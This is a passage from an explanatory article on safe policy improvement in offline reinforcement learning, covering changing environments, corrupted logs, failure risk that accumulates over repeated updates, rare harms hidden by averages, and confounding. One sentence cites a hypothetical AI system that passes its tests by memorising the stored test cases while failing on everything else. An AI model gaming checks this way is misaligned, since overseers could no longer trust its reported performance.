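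3. It randomly flips the signs of the gaps between the estimates and the curve, then refits the curve. Repeating this many times shows how uncertain the forecast is.
4. It installs the candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's forecast is above the upper bound on the baseline's.

The baseline needs a forecast too, because its past returns no longer show what its future returns will be. A conventional safety test corresponds to fitting a horizontal line in step 2.

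Chandak and colleagues compared SPIN with a conventional test in two simulations. In one, a recommendation system serves a user whose interests vary with the seasons. In the other, a program adjusts a doctor's initial insulin prescription for a diabetes patient whose sensitivity to insulin drifts. Both methods had a target failure rate of 5 percent. The table gives the results for the recommendation system at four speeds of change, averaged over 1,000 settings of each algorithm.

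| Speed of change | Conventional test: failures | SPIN: failures | Conventional test: gain over baseline | SPIN: gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The conventional test failed most often when change was slowest. Fast change makes the estimated returns vary widely, which widens the confidence intervals, so the test keeps the baseline. The intervals stay narrow when change is slow, but they are centered on outdated values. An owner who thinks the building has hardly changed since last winter is therefore in the situation where the test did worst.

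Testing still helped a great deal. A version that forecast future returns without a safety test failed in 38 to 40 percent of cases when the environment was changing. In the diabetes simulation, SPIN and the conventional test improved on the prescription by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near 5 percent.

SPIN is at a disadvantage when nothing changes, as the first row shows, because it estimates a trend that isn't there. Its confidence level is exact only in the limit of unlimited data, and at the higher speeds it failed slightly more often than intended. In the heating example, the guarantee also requires that the trend have no sudden breaks, such as new windows or a new tenant, and that the controller's actions not cause the change. If cold offices lead people to bring in electric heaters, the building's response depends on the policy, and SPIN's guarantee doesn't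 apply.

### False records in the log

A log can also be wrong even when the environment hasn't changed. Sensors fail, clerks mistype, and hospital staff leave notes that software can't read. The failure probability doesn't cover these errors, because it is calculated as if every record were accurate.

Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, examined how much false data the held-out safety test can withstand. ("Seldonian" algorithms give high-probability guarantees of this kind.) They ran the test on a policy worse than the baseline, using a log of 1,500 genuine runs to which they added false ones. A single false run was enough for the test to pass the worse policy with one method of estimating returns, while with another, false runs had to make up about 3 percent of the data. The results were the same in a small grid problem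 and a diabetes simulation.

These figures are for the most damaging false records possible, and most accidental errors would do less harm. The weakness is still real, because importance weighting can let a few runs dominate an estimate. Ozisik and Thomas point out that 3 percent could correspond to a morning's data from a badly configured insulin pump.

The defense limits how much any single record can count. The user states the largest number of false records the log might contain and how much distortion is tolerable, and the algorithm calculates the limit from these. In the paper's experiments, a strict setting made it much harder for false records to distort the test's result. But a strict limit also reduces the influence of genuine records, so the method keeps the baseline more often. The protection also depends on the stated maximum number of false records, which the user may have no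 good way to estimate. Someone who knows that two of the building's 40 thermometers are unreliable can make a reasonable guess, but that guess will leave out any fault nobody has noticed.

### Failure probabilities add up

Suppose the owner updates the controller 20 times, and each update has an independent 5 percent chance of installing a policy below the floor. The chance of at least one such policy passes one half at the 14th update and reaches 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, by the 20th. If the updates are not independent, the standard way to bound the total risk is the *union bound*, which adds the individual risks. For 20 updates the sum is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the bound does not rule out even a 100 percent chance of a bad policy.

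The paper that introduced high-confidence policy improvement mistakenly gave the limit over k rounds as 2δ, which would have meant a risk of at most 10 percent however long the process ran. After a reader pointed out the mistake, Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, acknowledged that the correct limit is kδ. Thomas left open whether the 64 percent formula applies to this algorithm, because its successive tests share training data and so are not independent.

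Here k counts tests, including those that lead to no change. In the Mountain Car experiments, the incremental algorithm ran a test after every 50 runs, or 18 tests over 900 runs. For 18 tests, the union bound allows up to a 90 percent chance of failure. An owner who tests a new candidate every month weakens the guarantee with each test, even if the old controller stays in place all year.

The actual risk may be much lower. The measured error rate in those experiments was below 0.6 percent per policy, and at 0.6 percent, 20 independent updates would carry a combined risk of about 11 percent. But the experiments were run in a simulator, so the owner can't assume the same error rate for the building.

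A better remedy is to set one failure probability for the controller's whole lifetime and divide it among the updates. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, do this for AI systems that run statistical tests, such as whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. Their concern is how often an updated system wrongly declares a result, rather than its expected return, but the arithmetic is the same. Apart from a small reserve, update number r gets a failure probability of

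δᵣ = 6δ / (π²r²)

These shares add up to δ even if the updates never end. With a lifetime δ of 0.05, the first update gets about 0.03, the second 0.0076 and the twentieth 0.000076.

The later tests are very strict, but they don't need vastly more data, because the confidence bound depends on the failure probability only through its logarithm. In Thomas and colleagues' bound, ln(2/δ) rises from 3.7 at δ = 0.05 to 10.2 at the twentieth update's share of the failure probability, so a test as precise as the original would need about 2.8 times as many runs.

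Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on two systems over ten rounds, with a language model proposing a change in each round. The target error rate was 5 percent. Without the scheme, error rates reached 9.8 and 18.3 percent, and with it they stayed at or below 4.5 percent. The systems kept 82 and 96 percent of the statistical power that the best choice of valid updates would have given. The scheme suits this problem well because Sun and colleagues can simulate as much fresh test data as they need, whereas the building produces one new run a day.

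Another approach is to update less often. In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) schedule updates in advance and limit the expected number that make the policy worse. Twenty updates with a 5 percent risk each produce one bad update on average, whether or not the risks are independent. The waits between updates are longer when improvements are small compared with the noise, so that each new policy is more likely to be a real improvement. According to their theory, tightening the risk limit tenfold adds only a fixed amount to the waiting times.

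Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on synthetic data and on data from a large stroke trial, where the schedules achieved better results than updating at regular intervals. But they estimate the risks from past learning runs, and they warn that errors in those estimates can make a schedule exceed its true limit. The limit also counts bad updates regardless of how bad each one is.

### Testing twice on the same data

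Thomas and colleagues' incremental algorithm has two versions, Daedalus and Daedalus2, which both split each new batch of runs between the training and test sets. Daedalus empties the test set whenever it accepts a new policy, while Daedalus2 keeps the old test data, so its test set grows with every batch and the confidence bounds tighten.

Reusing old test data breaks the separation between searching for a policy and testing it. The algorithm uses the first test set to help decide which policy to install. That policy generates the next batch of training data, from which the algorithm picks its next candidate. If the algorithm then tests this candidate partly on the old test data, it is using data that influenced the choice of candidate. Thomas and colleagues compare this to using an experiment's results to choose a hypothesis and then using the same results to test it.

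They still recommend Daedalus2 because they expect the bias to be small and the benefit of a larger test set to be large. The low error rate in their incremental experiments comes from Daedalus2, which the strict proof covers only until the policy first changes. SPIN also reuses its test data, and Chandak and colleagues judged the resulting error negligible compared with the error from ignoring change over time.

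That judgment is reasonable when the old data influence the next candidate only indirectly. It would be a poor guide when engineers look at each test result, adjust the learning method and try again on the same test set. Sun and colleagues describe the extreme case, a system that always passes the test because it gives the right answer on every stored test case, but gives the wrong answer on everything else. Their scheme avoids this problem by generating new data for each test, as the proof requires.

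### Slack and the choice of baseline

Slack can also accumulate across updates. Suppose the first controller has an expected return of 40, the slack is 1, and each new controller becomes the baseline for the next. The second controller may then earn as little as 39 and the third as little as 38. After 20 updates, the guaranteed minimum is 20. Every update could satisfy its own guarantee while the building gets steadily colder. In Wet Chicken, two updates with a slack of 8 would lower the guaranteed minimum from 29.5 to 13.5, below the 20.7 that random paddling earns.

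Such a *rolling baseline* also doesn't require later updates to recover from a bad one. If one update fails and installs a controller that earns 30, the next guarantee uses 30 as its baseline.

This kind of decline can happen without a single large mistake. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports a simulation in which each new diagnostic model was acceptable compared with the one before, even though it lost twice as much on one measure of accuracy as it gained on another. Quality consistently declined under an approval rule that compared each new model only with the latest approved one. Rules that required each model to be acceptable against all earlier approved models limited the decline.

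With a *fixed baseline*, the slack does not accumulate. If every new controller must earn at least 39, the floor is still 39 after 20 updates, although the failure probabilities still add up. Thomas and colleagues' experiments used a floor of this kind. Their algorithm also keeps a list of all the policies it has certified and runs the one with the highest predicted return, so it can drop a bad policy once new data reveal the problem.

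A fixed floor does not protect later gains. If the fifth controller earns 50, the sixth may earn 39 and still pass. Comparing each candidate with every earlier policy solves this, because the best earlier policy sets the floor, which can then rise but not fall. But the comparisons are only as good as the estimates of what the earlier policies earn.

Those estimates are harder to make if the building also changes. A floor of 39 based on the first winter means little ten years later, when the original controller might earn 35 or 45. The owner would need to estimate what that controller would earn now, using logs recorded under its successors. The more the successors differ from it, the more the importance weights vary and the less certain the estimate. Change also undermines the usual corrections for repeated testing. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary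 settings* (2020) points out that these corrections control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution over the whole period, and a longer series of updates makes that less likely.

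## Can a policy that is better on average still do more harm?

Even when all its assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only average performance. A new policy can raise that average and still cause more disasters than the old one, or leave a sizable group of people worse off.

### Unknown buildings and unlucky days

The building's owner is uncertain about how the building behaves, because the log is limited and the transition probabilities estimated from it may be wrong. The owner is also uncertain about how any particular day will go, because weather and visitors vary even in a building that the owner understands perfectly. In an early version of their paper, Laroche and colleagues call these *parametric* and *internal* uncertainty. A longer log reduces parametric uncertainty but not internal uncertainty.

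Laroche and colleagues write that safety against internal uncertainty requires a certain level of return on each individual run, and that this is critical where harmful behavior or a catastrophe is possible. Their method, like Scholl and colleagues', deals with parametric uncertainty, so its guarantee accounts for uncertainty about which building the owner has but averages the return over the days.

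Suppose, with simpler numbers than before, that the old controller earns exactly 10 every day. The new one saves gas by letting the building get colder at night, and on 99 percent of days it earns 11. On the other 1 percent a pipe freezes and bursts, and the return is −50. The expected return is

0.99 × 11 + 0.01 × (−50) = 10.39

The new controller is better than the baseline by the guarantee's standard, even with no slack. But it bursts about two pipes in a 180-day winter, compared with none under the baseline.

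Requiring more confidence doesn't help. If the owner could try out the new controller for as long as they liked, the usual normal approximation gives about 660 days for a test with δ = 0.05 to show that the average is above 10, and about 3,350 days with δ = 0.0001. The controller would eventually pass both tests. A smaller δ reduces the chance of wrongly concluding that the average is above 10, but here that conclusion is correct.

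The expected return does limit how often disasters can happen, if the reward penalizes them. With these numbers, the new controller would fail the test if pipes burst on more than 1 day in 61. If a burst pipe scored −10,000, the limit would be about 1 day in 10,000. A designer can therefore make the average as sensitive to disasters as they like by increasing the penalty.

This requires more data. The assumption-free bound of Thomas and colleagues uses rescaled returns, and when returns run from −10,000 to 11, a gain of one point is about a ten-thousandth of the range. Even with trial runs of the new controller and no burst pipes, the bound's last term would be larger than the gain until the test set held about 86,000 days.

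### What the "worst 1 percent" measures

SPI papers usually report the average result alongside a worst-case score, the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average of the worst results. In the maze experiments of Laroche and colleagues, each result is the expected return of one trained policy, so the worst 1 percent are the 1,000 worst of 100,000 policies. The score therefore doesn't measure rare disasters among the runs of any one policy.

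Moves in the maze sometimes go astray, so some of the baseline's runs take much longer than others and earn less. Its performance is still a single number, 0.4, because the baseline is the same whatever the dataset. Similarly, if all 100,000 datasets had led to the pipe-bursting controller, its worst-1-percent score would be 10.39, higher than the old controller's 10, even though the worst 1 percent of its *days* average −50.

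In the helicopter experiment, even the fixed baseline has a worst-10-percent score below its average. Laroche and colleagues explain that they could not evaluate policies exactly in this experiment, so the score also includes evaluation errors. The score still does not measure the worst flights.

The score is valuable for its real purpose. One competing method, RaMDP, subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions. Its average performance in the maze was among the best, but on small datasets its worst 1 percent of policies fell below the baseline. Laroche and colleagues remark that the good average hides catastrophic runs, meaning runs of the whole training procedure. A good average could also hide catastrophic days in the building, and the experiments don't address this.

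SPIBB may still prevent some disasters within a run. In an early version of their paper, Laroche and colleagues point out that actions a baseline rarely takes are likely to be dangerous. They logged 12 million runs in a maze where hitting a wall loses 10 points, and some actions still never appeared. They also counted how many moves toward a wall would appear exactly once in a log. This number peaked at about 1,000 runs, and ordinary learning did worse with 1,000 runs than with 10. SPIBB keeps the baseline's probabilities for these rarely seen actions.

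An action can also be common in the log and only rarely disastrous, so a high count doesn't show that it is safe. If an action goes wrong 1 percent of the time, seven samples, the threshold tuned for Wet Chicken, have a 93 percent chance of including no accident. With a threshold of 100, the chance is still 37 percent.

### Who loses when the average rises

In many applications, each run corresponds to one person, such as a patient in treatment or a user of a website. The expected return then averages over people as well as over chance. If 90 percent of patients gain 2 points under a new policy and 10 percent lose 10, the average rises by 0.8 and the policy counts as no worse than the baseline.

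In this example, the owner of the policy knows how many people lose. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that usually nobody can know. Kallus considers outcomes that are either good or bad, and calls a person harmed by a change if their outcome would have been good under the old option but is bad under the new one. The data never contain both outcomes for the same person. Suppose half of the users shown the old version of a website click, and half of those shown the new version do too. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over one half of the users and put off the other half, and the data would look the same either way.

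Kallus proves that even unlimited data from a randomized trial can determine the fraction of people harmed only in special cases. In these cases, for almost every group of people who look the same in the data, either the two policies choose the same option or at least one option has a certain outcome.

Data can provide a range for the fraction of people harmed. Everyone who is harmed would have succeeded under the old option and fails under the new one, so the harmed fraction can't exceed the old success rate or the new failure rate. It must also be at least as large as any fall in the success rate. Kallus applies these limits within each group identifiable in the data and then averages over the groups. He proves that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions.

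Take an invented example, in which an agency replaces one job program with another and records who finds work:

| Participants | Found work, old program | Found work, new program | Possible share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with no other information | 40% | 45% | 0–40% |
| Younger half | 60% | 80% | 0–20% |
| Older half | 20% | 10% | 10–20% |
| Everyone, using the two age groups | 40% | 45% | 5–20% |

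The overall success rate rises by 5 percentage points. Without the participants' ages, the agency can't rule out that the new program harms nobody, or that it harms 40 percent of them. With the ages, the agency can narrow this range and prove that the program harms at least 5 percent.

Kallus finds the same pattern in data from a real experiment with unemployed people in France, some of whom received job counseling from public providers and some from private ones. Moving everyone from private to public counseling would slightly raise the share who find work within six months, so an official might well do it, especially if it saved money. The lower limit on the fraction harmed is zero without information about the participants, but taking their recorded characteristics into account raises it above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people would lose from the change, although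 the data can't identify them.

### Protection for groups

SPIBB handles part of this problem well. Scholl and colleagues state its bound for every starting state, not only on average across them, and they prove that their repaired soft method is safe from all states at once. If the state includes a patient's age and diagnosis, the new policy's expected return for each combination can fall below the baseline's by at most the slack. The 10-point loss for a tenth of the patients would break the guarantee unless the slack were at least 10. Patients with a rare combination may have too few records to reach the threshold, in which case SPIBB keeps the baseline's treatment for them.

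High-confidence policy improvement doesn't offer this protection, because it tests a single average over all runs. An owner who cares about particular groups therefore has a reason to prefer SPIBB, if there is enough data to keep the slack small. The version of SPIBB's bound that covers every state doesn't subtract the estimated gain, so its slack can be larger than the slack for the usual starting state.

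The protection covers only groups that the state distinguishes. If the log doesn't record a gene that makes a drug dangerous, carriers and other patients share a state, and gains for the others can outweigh the carriers' losses. SPIBB's proof also assumes that the recorded variables form a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. An unrecorded gene that affects a patient throughout treatment violates that assumption.

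Within a group, the bound again covers only an average. If a policy changes a group's treatment only where the group's success rate doesn't fall, Kallus's lower limit on the share of people harmed is zero, so the data can never be used to prove that the policy harmed anyone. The upper limit may still be well above zero. In the younger half in the job example, up to 20 percent could lose although the group gains overall.

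### Certifying the whole distribution

The obvious technical remedy is to certify something other than the average. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, show how to estimate the entire distribution of a new policy's returns from a log recorded under an old one. Their method, UnO, uses the same importance weights as high-confidence policy improvement. But it applies them to a yes-or-no question, whether a run's return was at or below some value v:

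F(v) = (1/n) × (sum of the weights of all logged runs with a return of v or less)

This estimates the share of the new policy's runs that would return v or less. With v = 0 in the heating example, it estimates the share of days that would be disastrous under the new controller.

UnO computes a confidence interval for F at several values of v and divides the allowed failure probability, δ, among them. Because F never decreases as v rises, the intervals also bound it at every value in between. Together they form a band that contains the whole true curve with probability at least 1 − δ. UnO can then bound any measure the user chooses, such as the median or the average of the worst 1 percent of runs, by finding the least favorable curve in the band. All these bounds hold simultaneously with that same probability.

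This answers the objection about averages, because the old controller's worst 1 percent of days average 10 and the new one's average −50, so a test on that measure would reject the new controller. In simulations that included diabetes treatment and a recommendation system, UnO's bounds on the average were competitive with those of a method designed only for averages. Bounds on tail measures such as CVaR needed more data to become tight than bounds on the median did. Chandak and colleagues evaluate given policies with UnO and leave its use for choosing new ones to future work.

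Even a perfect estimate of the distribution would not solve Kallus's problem. In the website example, half the users click under each version, so the two distributions are identical, but the change may have made anywhere from none to half of the users worse off.

UnO also requires that any outcome the new policy could produce has a sufficient chance of occurring under the old one. The heating example doesn't meet this requirement. If the old controller has always earned exactly 10, it can't have taken the actions that burst pipes, so its log contains no information about them.

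Suppose instead that the old controller causes a burst pipe on 1 day in 10,000, and the new one causes a burst on 1 day in 100 because it takes the actions that burst pipes more often. About 91 percent of 900-day logs from the old controller would contain no burst pipe, so the estimated rate for the new controller would be zero. If a log did contain one, that day would have a weight of about 100, and the estimate would jump to 11 percent. The estimates average out to the correct 1 percent over all possible logs, but the owner has only one log, and its estimate would be either zero or far too high.

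### Learning to avoid bad tails

Another approach is to account for bad runs during learning. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* for a broad family of risk measures that includes CVaR. Their algorithms use pessimistic estimates wherever the log leaves uncertainty. One version applies the risk measure at every step. The other applies it once to the total reward of a run, so it must track the reward collected so far. A heating controller of this second type might take fewer risks after a morning of low reward.

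The guarantee limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best policy by the chosen measure. The best policy is at least as good as the baseline, so this also limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the baseline. But the limit depends on how often the old controller visited the situations that the best policy would visit. The owner doesn't know the best policy, so they can't calculate the limit from the log.

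Errors also matter more when the risk score covers a smaller share of the worst runs. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, an error in the estimated returns can affect the score for the worst share α of runs up to 1/α times as much as it would affect the average. For the worst 1 percent, that is up to 100 times as much. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) has a guarantee with the same 1/α dependence for policies that learn by trial and error. Under that guarantee, halving α requires four times as many runs for the same accuracy.

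### How many runs rule out a rare harm

A simple calculation gives the minimum evidence needed for very rare harms. Suppose the owner wants 95 percent confidence that the new controller bursts a pipe on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, and has only a record of accident-free days. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of n independent days without an accident would be (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about 30,000 days, or 167 winters.

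This is the most favorable case, because it assumes that no pipe bursts. A test that allows one accident needs about 47,000 days. Raising confidence from 95 to 99 percent increases the number of accident-free days needed by only about half, to about 46,000, but ruling out a harm ten times as rare takes ten times as many days. SPI methods let the user choose δ, which sets the confidence level, and tightening it takes fewer additional days than ruling out a rarer harm.

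The 30,000 days must also come from running the new controller. Days under the old one count in full only if the two behave alike, in which case there is little to test. A guarantee computed before the first deployment can't use any days under the new controller, and collecting them would require the risky trial that using old data was meant to avoid.

Some applications produce runs much faster. If each visit counts as a run, a recommendation system with a million users could collect 30,000 runs of a new policy in an afternoon by giving it to 3 percent of them. This would be a real test for rare harms, but those 30,000 users would bear the risk while it lasted.

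The runs also have to be independent and typical of later use. A company that installed the heating controller in 1,000 buildings would have 30,000 building-days of data after a month. If the month was mild, none of that data would show what happens to the pipes in a hard frost. A later frost could burst pipes in many of the buildings on the same night.

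## What does the new policy inherit from the old one?

Suppose the old heating controller bursts a pipe on 1 day in 100. A new controller that bursts pipes just as often and otherwise performs equally well has the same expected return, so it satisfies the guarantee even if no drop in return is allowed. The guarantee only compares the new controller with the old one and doesn't limit how dangerous both can be.

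Galesloot and colleagues call the safety of the baseline a "critical assumption" for SPIBB, because SPIBB keeps the baseline wherever the log has too little data to improve on it. The new policy can also inherit flaws through the log if the old decision-maker acted on facts that nobody recorded.

### Copied mistakes

SPIBB makes the new policy take rarely logged actions with the same probability as the baseline. In an early version of their paper, Laroche and colleagues warn that this can be "toxic" if those actions were mistakes or experiments. Suppose the old controller chose low in 1 percent of its hard-frost decisions to see how fast the building cools. A log with 400 such decisions contains about four of these experiments. Even if a pipe burst after every one, with a threshold of 100 the new controller must keep choosing low 1 percent of the time. SPIBB could drop the action only after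 about 10,000 hard-frost decisions, which would take 25 winters at 400 a winter, and a rarer mistake would take even longer to drop.

Laroche and colleagues compare SPIBB with two variants in a state with four actions. One variant can lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it, and the other drops rare actions altogether. The table shows such a case.

| Action | Estimated value | Rare in the log? | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant that never raises rare actions | Variant that drops rare actions |
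|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 2 | No | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 3 | No | 30% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| D | 4 | Yes | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

SPIBB moves probability from B to C, the better of the two common actions, and leaves A and D alone. The never-raise variant also removes A, which has a low estimated value, and leaves D at 20 percent. If the estimates are right, the average value in this state rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0 under SPIBB and 3.2 under the never-raise variant.

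The estimates for A and D rest on few observations, so A may be a good action whose recorded results happened to be poor. This is why the never-raise variant has no proof of safety. Dropping every rare action is riskier still. Laroche and colleagues built a maze baseline that tends to walk along the walls, where stray moves hurt performance. Its rare moves away from the wall were the right ones. At some log sizes, the variant that drops rare actions removed them, and both its average and its worst results fell sharply.

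A rare action may be one of the baseline's mistakes or one of its few good decisions, and a log with few examples of it isn't enough to tell which. Laroche and colleagues add that SPIBB's copying may be an advantage if data collection continues, because the policy keeps trying the rare actions and eventually learns their value. In the building, more pipes would burst before the policy learned that low is a bad setting in a hard frost.

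High-confidence policy improvement has no rule that makes the new policy copy the baseline, so a candidate policy can be free of the baseline's mistakes immediately. But if no candidate passes the test, the baseline stays in use with all its mistakes.

### Facts missing from the log

Now suppose the old decision-maker is a doctor who decides whether to give each of 200 patients a drug. The doctor can see how ill each patient is, but the log doesn't record it.

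| Patients | Number | Given the drug | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 100 | 80 | 50% | 30% |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 20 | 90% | 80% |

The drug helps both groups. But most of the patients who received it were severely ill, so only 58 percent of treated patients recovered, compared with 70 percent of untreated ones. Overall, 64 percent of the doctor's patients recovered. Based on the log, treating nobody appears to raise this rate to 70 percent, but it would actually lower it to 55 percent.

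Statisticians call this *confounding*, which happens when an unrecorded fact influences both the decision and the outcome. The usual safeguards don't help. Both options appear 100 times, so SPIBB at its usual practical thresholds would treat them as well covered. Splitting the log into training and test sets leaves the same bias in both, and a larger log only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports the same problem with conservative Q-learning, a popular offline method that lowers the estimated value of poorly covered actions, and adding good-quality data doesn't solve it.

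Hormone replacement therapy is a real example. In an observational study of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American research program, women who took hormones had 40 to 50 percent less coronary heart disease. A randomized trial in the same program found that hormones increased heart disease, so much that its organizers stopped the treatment early. One explanation is that the women who chose hormones also tended to exercise and eat well. After the trial, hormone prescriptions fell by 80 percent.

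Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use these data to test a method that allows for confounding. They point out that the earlier work of Thomas and colleagues and of Petrik and colleagues does not consider it. Their method requires the user to limit how strongly hidden facts can have influenced the decisions:

1/Γ ≤ (true odds of the recorded decision) / (odds estimated from the log) ≤ Γ

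The odds of a decision are its probability p divided by 1 − p. The "true" odds depend on how the patient would respond to the treatment, which a doctor may partly foresee from facts outside the log. Γ = 1 means hidden facts played no part. If a doctor treated half of all similar patients in the log, Γ = 2 allows the true probability for any one of them to be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds.

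The method works with importance weights, which are 1 divided by the probability of the recorded decision. In the drug example, every untreated patient would normally have a weight of 2. With Γ = 2, the weight can be anything from 1.5 to 3. The worst case for treating nobody gives the 70 untreated patients who recovered a weight of 1.5 and the 30 who didn't a weight of 3:

(70 × 1.5) / (70 × 1.5 + 30 × 3) = 53.8%

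This worst case is below the doctor's 64 percent, so a cautious owner of the policy would keep the doctor. With Γ = 1.2, however, the worst case is 66 percent, and the harmful policy would pass, as it would for any Γ below about 1.31. The hidden influence on the untreated patients in this example corresponds to Γ = 2, but nobody could learn that from the log.

Kallus and Zhou search for the policy whose worst-case performance relative to a baseline is best. They prove that, with high probability, this policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the log grows. The proof requires Γ to be large enough to cover the real confounding. The baseline must also be a rule based on recorded facts, such as treating nobody or following a written guideline. The doctor's actual practice is not such a rule, because it depends on severity, which the log does not record.

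In the hormone study, they trained policies on records of 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women from the trial. The baseline was to treat nobody. They scored each outcome by systolic blood pressure, with an assumed credit for the treatment's other benefits, and tried many sizes of credit. The results depended on this choice:

- When the credit was small, the robust method gave almost nobody hormones, while standard methods did harm.
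- When the credit was moderate, standard methods still did worse than treating nobody, but the robust method found an improvement if Γ was also moderate. It tended to treat younger women.
- When the credit was large, treatment was good for nearly everyone. The robust method treated too few women and did worse than the standard methods.

Although the confounding in this experiment is real, the credit is made up, so the results are about the method and don't show how to prescribe hormones.

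To choose Γ, Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, most variables other than age changed the odds by a factor of at most about 1.2. They estimate that a policy trained with Γ = 1.14 was no worse than the baseline for confounding up to that level. But this is reassuring only if no unrecorded variable matters as much as age. In the drug example, the harmful policy would have been approved under a limit of 1.2.

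Later methods make the comparison more flexible and more precise. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) extends a worst-case comparison against treating nobody so that the baseline can be any given rule. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives an exact formula for the worst-case loss. In its simulations, its method handled increasing confounding, while Kallus and Zhou's did not. The user must still supply the limit for both methods.

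Confounding is mainly a problem when people made the decisions. If the old heating controller is a program and the log contains all its inputs, no hidden information affected its decisions. Confounding returns if a caretaker sometimes overrode the controller after noticing an open window that the log doesn't record.

### Imitating an unknown baseline

Confounding also makes the doctor hard to copy. A policy trained on the log to imitate the doctor would give the drug to half of all patients at random, because the log doesn't record who was severely ill. It would cure 62.5 percent of patients, compared with the doctor's 64 percent, and more data of the same kind wouldn't close the gap.

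Even without confounding, a copy made from limited data is imperfect. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* covers the case where nobody has access to the baseline, as in medicine or customer service, where people made the logged decisions. In each state, it sets an action's probability to the share of visits on which the old decision-maker chose it. SPIBB then uses this copy as its baseline. The guarantee still refers to the true baseline, but with an additional slack of

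[2R_max / (1 − γ)] × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

Here R_max is the largest possible reward and N is the number of runs in the log. The failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′ to allow for the possibility that the copy is inaccurate by chance.

No setting of the algorithm can reduce this slack. According to the paper, if one did, someone could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and get a guarantee of doing at least as well as that policy.

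In the paper's test problems, the additional slack can be larger than any possible return. These problems have 50 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so no return can exceed 1. With 2,000 runs, the largest log tested, and δ′ = 0.05, the slack is about 15.6. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 49 million runs.

In practice the copies did much better than this. On these problems, SPIBB performed slightly better on average with the copy than with the true baseline. The simulated helicopter was a harder problem. The table shows the average returns over 1,000 logs of each size and how often the trained policy beat the true baseline's average. One copy came from a neural network and the other from counts of similar situations.

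| Steps in the log | Baseline given to the method | Return of that baseline | Return of SPIBB | SPIBB beats true baseline | Soft-SPIBB beats true baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | True baseline | 2.27 | 2.85 | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| 3,000 | Neural-network copy | 1.47 | 2.29 | 58.2% | 76.0% |
| 3,000 | Count-based copy | 1.22 | 2.23 | 51.4% | 78.5% |
| 10,000 | True baseline | 2.27 | 3.34 | 99.2% | 100.0% |
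| 10,000 | Neural-network copy | 1.88 | 2.97 | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | Count-based copy | 1.26 | 2.75 | 93.0% | 98.0% |

With 3,000 logged steps, SPIBB recovered most of the performance lost to a poor copy of the baseline, but nearly half of its policies were no better than the true baseline. With the same amount of data, ordinary deep learning beat the true baseline in only 0.1 percent of cases.

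### Is the baseline a safe fallback?

The original program or person, if still available, is a better fallback than an imitation. Returning to the true baseline earns 2.27, compared with 1.47 for the neural-network copy. In small tabular problems, the copy chooses uniformly at random in any state missing from the log. If the heating log contains no boiler failure, a controller copied this way would respond to the first one by picking a setting at random.

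Even the true baseline may be a weak fallback in SPIBB. SPIBB relies on the baseline most heavily in states that are rare in the log, and because the baseline generated the log, these are the states where it has the shortest record. An engineer may have good reasons to trust the old controller at −25°C, but those reasons can't come from the log if the temperature has never fallen that low. High-confidence policy improvement has an advantage here because it falls back to the whole baseline, which then meets the usual mix of situations, so its overall record applies.

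The old controller's record is the best reply to the objection that the baseline may be unsafe. After years of operation, the owner knows roughly how often the controller bursts pipes. The tenants and the insurer already bear this risk, and they will continue to bear it if the owner rejects a replacement for being only as safe as the old controller. The objection is therefore a weak reason not to install the replacement, even though it is a good reason not to call it safe.

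The reply is weaker if the new policy is used in more places than the old one was. A company that installs the new controller in 1,000 buildings, each with a 1 percent daily chance of a burst pipe, should expect ten burst pipes a day. The old controller's record in one building doesn't show that this risk is acceptable in the others. To be fair, the new controller should be compared with whatever controls those buildings now.

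Another reply is that the owner can set the floor above the baseline's performance. But if no candidate reaches that floor, the baseline stays in use, so a high floor can keep a bad baseline running for longer unless the owner has a third option, such as a simple thermostat. A policy could also raise its average to the floor by saving gas rather than by preventing burst pipes.

### A shield built from the log

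An owner who wants to limit burst pipes directly needs an absolute limit. Galesloot and colleagues combine SPI with a *shield*, a filter that removes dangerous actions before the method chooses among the rest. Most shields require a model of all the dynamics that matter for safety. This one requires less:

- a list of unsafe states to avoid and target states to reach
- knowledge of which next states each action can lead to, but not the probabilities
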